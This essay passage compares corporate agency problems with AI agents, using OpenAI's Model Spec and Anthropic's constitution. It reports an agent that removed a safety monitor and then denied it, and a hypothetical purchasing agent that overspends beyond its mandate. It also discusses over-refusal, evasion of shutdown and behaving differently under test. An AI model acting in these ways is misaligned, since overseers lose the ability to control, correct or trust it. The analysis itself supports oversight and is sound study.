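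The benefit may be real, and the office manager might have agreed to it. But the agent didn't know whether the company could spare the money or had a better use for it. And unlike a chief executive who gives away her company's money while owning shares in it, the agent paid none of the cost.

An AI agent is in some ways less suspect than an executive. It has no old university to favor and no bonus to lose, so when it cites the environment to justify a choice, it probably isn't covering for a private interest. But its users can't easily check. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. If agents could pay extra for good causes, a customer with that bill would struggle to tell whether the agent had acted on principle or made a mistake. And an agent that may cite price, emissions, working conditions or local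 jobs can defend almost any order afterwards, because most suppliers do best on at least one such measure.

The agent's developer might have a private interest even if the agent doesn't. A company that earned commissions from certain suppliers would benefit if its shopping agent could favor them on environmental grounds. OpenAI (2025) forbade its models from pursuing revenue for the company. In its example, a user short of money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and the model replies that the free one may be enough.

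### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

That ban comes from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

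Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, which also names three principals (the parties the model works for) but leaves more to the model's judgment.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of principals | OpenAI, developers, users | Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude), users, but not as a strict ranking |
| What users can't override | "Root" rules, most of them prohibitions | A short list of absolute limits, such as no help with biological weapons |
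| When the model should refuse | When a higher-ranking rule requires it | When an absolute limit applies, or when it judges that the harm clearly outweighs the benefit |
| Acting unasked to help outsiders | Forbidden without an instruction (2025 version) | Tightly limited |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative | Forbidden (2025 version) | Ruled out in practice for now |

The purchasing agent would have broken both companies' rules. OpenAI required an agent to stay within the scope its user had agreed to, even when going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. It told models to consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but to "never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed". Anthropic lets Claude suggest an alternative or decline a task, but asks it to be open when it declines and not to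 do something different from what the user requested.

The 2026 Model Spec also addresses a subtler excuse for departing from instructions, that the agent knew what the user really wanted. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. An agent told to order the cheapest option must therefore do so even if it has noticed that the office manager cares about recycling. One of OpenAI's new examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed.

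However, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as spending money and deleting files, from the root level, which users cannot override, to one they can. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but it may make little difference because users could already authorize side effects by giving the agent a wider scope.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

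OpenAI still decides some moral questions when it writes the root rules. But it does so in advance and in public, so people can object to a rule before an agent applies it to them, which they couldn't do with a judgment the agent made while handling an order.

Mowshowitz thinks the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has widened. OpenAI still gives its models rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and the new Model Spec drops sections that told models to love humanity and be curious. But OpenAI has moved a little toward Anthropic on judgment. It says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Both companies now want models to understand what matters to people, and both restrict what a model may do about it without being asked.

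### Refusing and acting unasked

An agent that always obeyed its user would be dangerous to everyone else. Colin Mayer's objection to strict shareholder value also applies to such an agent, because it would do any harm to outsiders that its user's orders required. Desai and Riedl imagine someone hostile to the US government who orders an agent to produce 200,000 false social media posts about American politicians, disguised to look like the work of many people.

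Often the user doesn't ask for the harm. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers an agent whose user gives it $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't mentioned fake reviews or counterfeit goods, but a decent employee wouldn't assume they were allowed.

These cases justify refusing but not acting unasked. When an agent refuses, the user finds out at once and can argue, do the job himself or look for another agent. The people he might have hurt are no worse off than if the agent had never existed. An agent that acts unasked can choose from countless actions that would benefit somebody, and its user may never find out what it did. The right to refuse therefore gives an agent much less power than the right to improve the world on its own initiative.

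Refusal can still do damage. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll may leave people unpaid. If a few models did most of the world's office work and all refused the same legal task, their developers would in effect have banned it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI says the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Anyone who thinks tobacco companies do terrible harm will think the model's obedience hurts other people. OpenAI is in effect leaving legislators to deal with that harm, as Bebchuk and Tallarita would leave them to deal with the harm that companies do.

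The hardest cases are those in which refusing to help doesn't prevent the harm. Suppose an agent that handles a company's email discovers that managers are hiding a dangerous defect in a car seat. It can refuse to write a reassuring letter to customers, but that won't warn parents. Under both companies' rules, it should raise the problem with the people it works for and not contact a regulator on its own, even though a child could be hurt as a result.

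The case for this restriction is that an agent may have seen only a few of the relevant messages, and those may have been forged. A model that repeatedly misreads evidence could falsely accuse hundreds of companies, while a human whistleblower who makes the same mistake harms one. Separately, OpenAI automatically monitors use of its models and, after a person has reviewed a case, may report imminent threats of serious physical harm or other severe dangers to public safety to the authorities. This leaves the decision to a person, but it works only if the monitoring flags the right emails.

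Discretion also invites manipulation. In Cespa and Cestone's model, activists campaign for a manager who will make concessions to them. Similarly, an agent that could break its instructions for a good enough cause would give every supplier a reason to present itself as a good cause. OpenAI anticipated a crude version of this tactic, in which someone tells the model that thousands of people will die unless it complies, and told models not to let such arguments change how they apply higher-ranking rules. Agents can also be talked into bad deals without any appeal to a good cause. Desai and Riedl cite an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, and customers persuaded it to sell things at a loss.

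### Whom an agent should serve

Legal scholars have approached these questions through the agency problem and the much older common law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of two parts of that law, the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both when training models. Under a duty of loyalty, a purchasing agent would buy the $40 paper or ask the user.

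They also notice that calling an agent "responsible" raises the question "responsible to whom?", and they consider both individual users and whole communities. The two will sometimes conflict, and an agent then needs to know which comes first. Jensen's complaint about stakeholder theory applies fully here. If a developer told its agents to balance the interests of everyone affected, without ranking them, users could not show that any particular choice was wrong.

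*Governing AI Agents* and a paper by a philosopher at Durham University both argue that the user's interests aren't the only ones that should count. Kolt lists inclusivity, visibility and liability as the principles that new technical and legal systems for AI agents should support. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system can go wrong in three separate ways:

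- its formal objective may fail to capture what people want from it;
- the people responsible may be unable to see or verify what it is doing;
- it may serve one group at the expense of another.

Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. LaCroix's example is software that uses biased records of past arrests to predict where crime will happen. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected, and a police department satisfied with the software might never notice the problem. He concludes that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

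This is a strong argument against letting the user's wishes decide everything, but it doesn't support an agent that overrides its user. LaCroix wants institutions in which affected communities can contest how others set a system's objectives and evaluate it. Residents could have a say in the rules for policing software without the software deciding when to ignore the police. A town that wants companies to buy cleaner paper can tax dirtier paper, which would raise its price for every purchasing agent.

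The legal scholars disagree more sharply about how well people can control agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems will work, because incentives, monitoring and punishment are hard to apply to software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at enormous speed and scale. Desai and Riedl reply that software may be easier to monitor than a person. An agent also has to reach banks and shops through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, and the server can reject its requests. Each point seems right about different risks. A bank can stop a payment above a set limit whatever the agent's reasons, but it can't tell that a permitted payment went to the wrong paper mill.

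### What models say and what they do

An AI agent's account of its own behavior can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A single incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is reason enough for developers and users not to rely on what an agent says about itself.

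Written rules don't guarantee a model's behavior either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. In March 2026 the company released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. It says its models have improved broadly over time, though a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

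The closest parallel to managerial entrenchment would be an agent that made itself hard to correct. OpenAI told its models not to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown, or accumulate computing power, credentials or other resources for their own sake, though the ban isn't evidence that models do these things. Removing a safety monitor comes close to entrenchment, because monitoring is one way people find out that a model needs correcting, but an agent might also remove a monitor simply because it got in the way of a task.

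LaCroix argues that a human agent has her own interests, while an AI agent has only the objectives people program into it, so a conflict arises only when people specify those objectives badly. But OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach a model something its developers never intended. Such a model may behave as if it had aims that nobody gave it, and its conflict with its users would then be real wherever those aims came from.

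### Using the corporate evidence on AI agents

None of the studies of executives tested software, so applying their findings to AI agents is an inference. OpenAI's rules and the legal scholars' proposals agree with that inference on several points, which makes it somewhat safer.

The signatories of the Business Roundtable's Statement had better ESG scores than other companies but also more legal violations. Asking a model about its values is a bit like reading a company's ESG score, because good answers don't guarantee good conduct. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing agent will overspend on good causes should give it orders in which the greener option costs more, and record what it buys. If the agent follows instructions in all 200 trials, the true rate of departures could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. At 10,000 orders a month, that would be 150 unauthorized purchases.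 The trials are also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it notices a test. Partly for this reason, OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

Setting the standard in advance is as useful with agents as with managers. OpenAI wanted the user and the agent to agree beforehand on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before it books a business trip to London. The office manager could use the same method to allow some generosity, for instance by letting the agent pay up to 5 percent more for recycled paper. Since the recycled paper in the office manager's case costs 15 percent more, the agent would buy the cheaper kind, and anyone could check that it had chosen correctly. The 5 percent limit is a fixed exchange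 rate between goals, which Jensen's argument allows, and the office manager sets it rather than the agent.

Explicit limits protect outsiders better than an agent's good intentions do. Like the binding rules in Cespa and Cestone's model, a law against buying from polluting mills would apply to every purchasing agent, whichever company built it. But rules can't cover everything. If the cheapest supplier turned out to use forced labor, an agent with no discretion would still place the order. An agent needs enough judgment to recognize that something is wrong and stop, which is a much smaller power than choosing a replacement and paying for it.

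Masulis and Reza want companies to disclose gifts to charities connected with their executives. The equivalent for an agent would be to note on the receipt that it paid $6 a box more than necessary, and why. Kolt's call for visibility supports this, and Desai and Riedl go further and want agents to explain themselves before they act as well as afterwards. An explanation in advance is more useful to the office manager, who can still say no. The agent shouldn't keep the only record, since an agent that denies removing a monitor could also deny overspending. The supplier's invoice and the bank's payment log are records that don't depend on the agent's honesty.

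People also need to keep both the formal authority and the practical ability to correct an agent. If an office let one agent handle every supplier, contract and password for five years, it might find the agent as hard to remove as OpenAI's directors found Sam Altman. The current Model Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown, to flag their disagreements openly, and not to get around restrictions by delegating the work. OpenAI also wanted every grant of autonomy to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone renews the grant.

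These rules help less when the fault is in the model. The office manager can return the paper and switch the agent off, but only the developer can retrain the model. Until it does, every other office that uses the model may keep getting the expensive paper.
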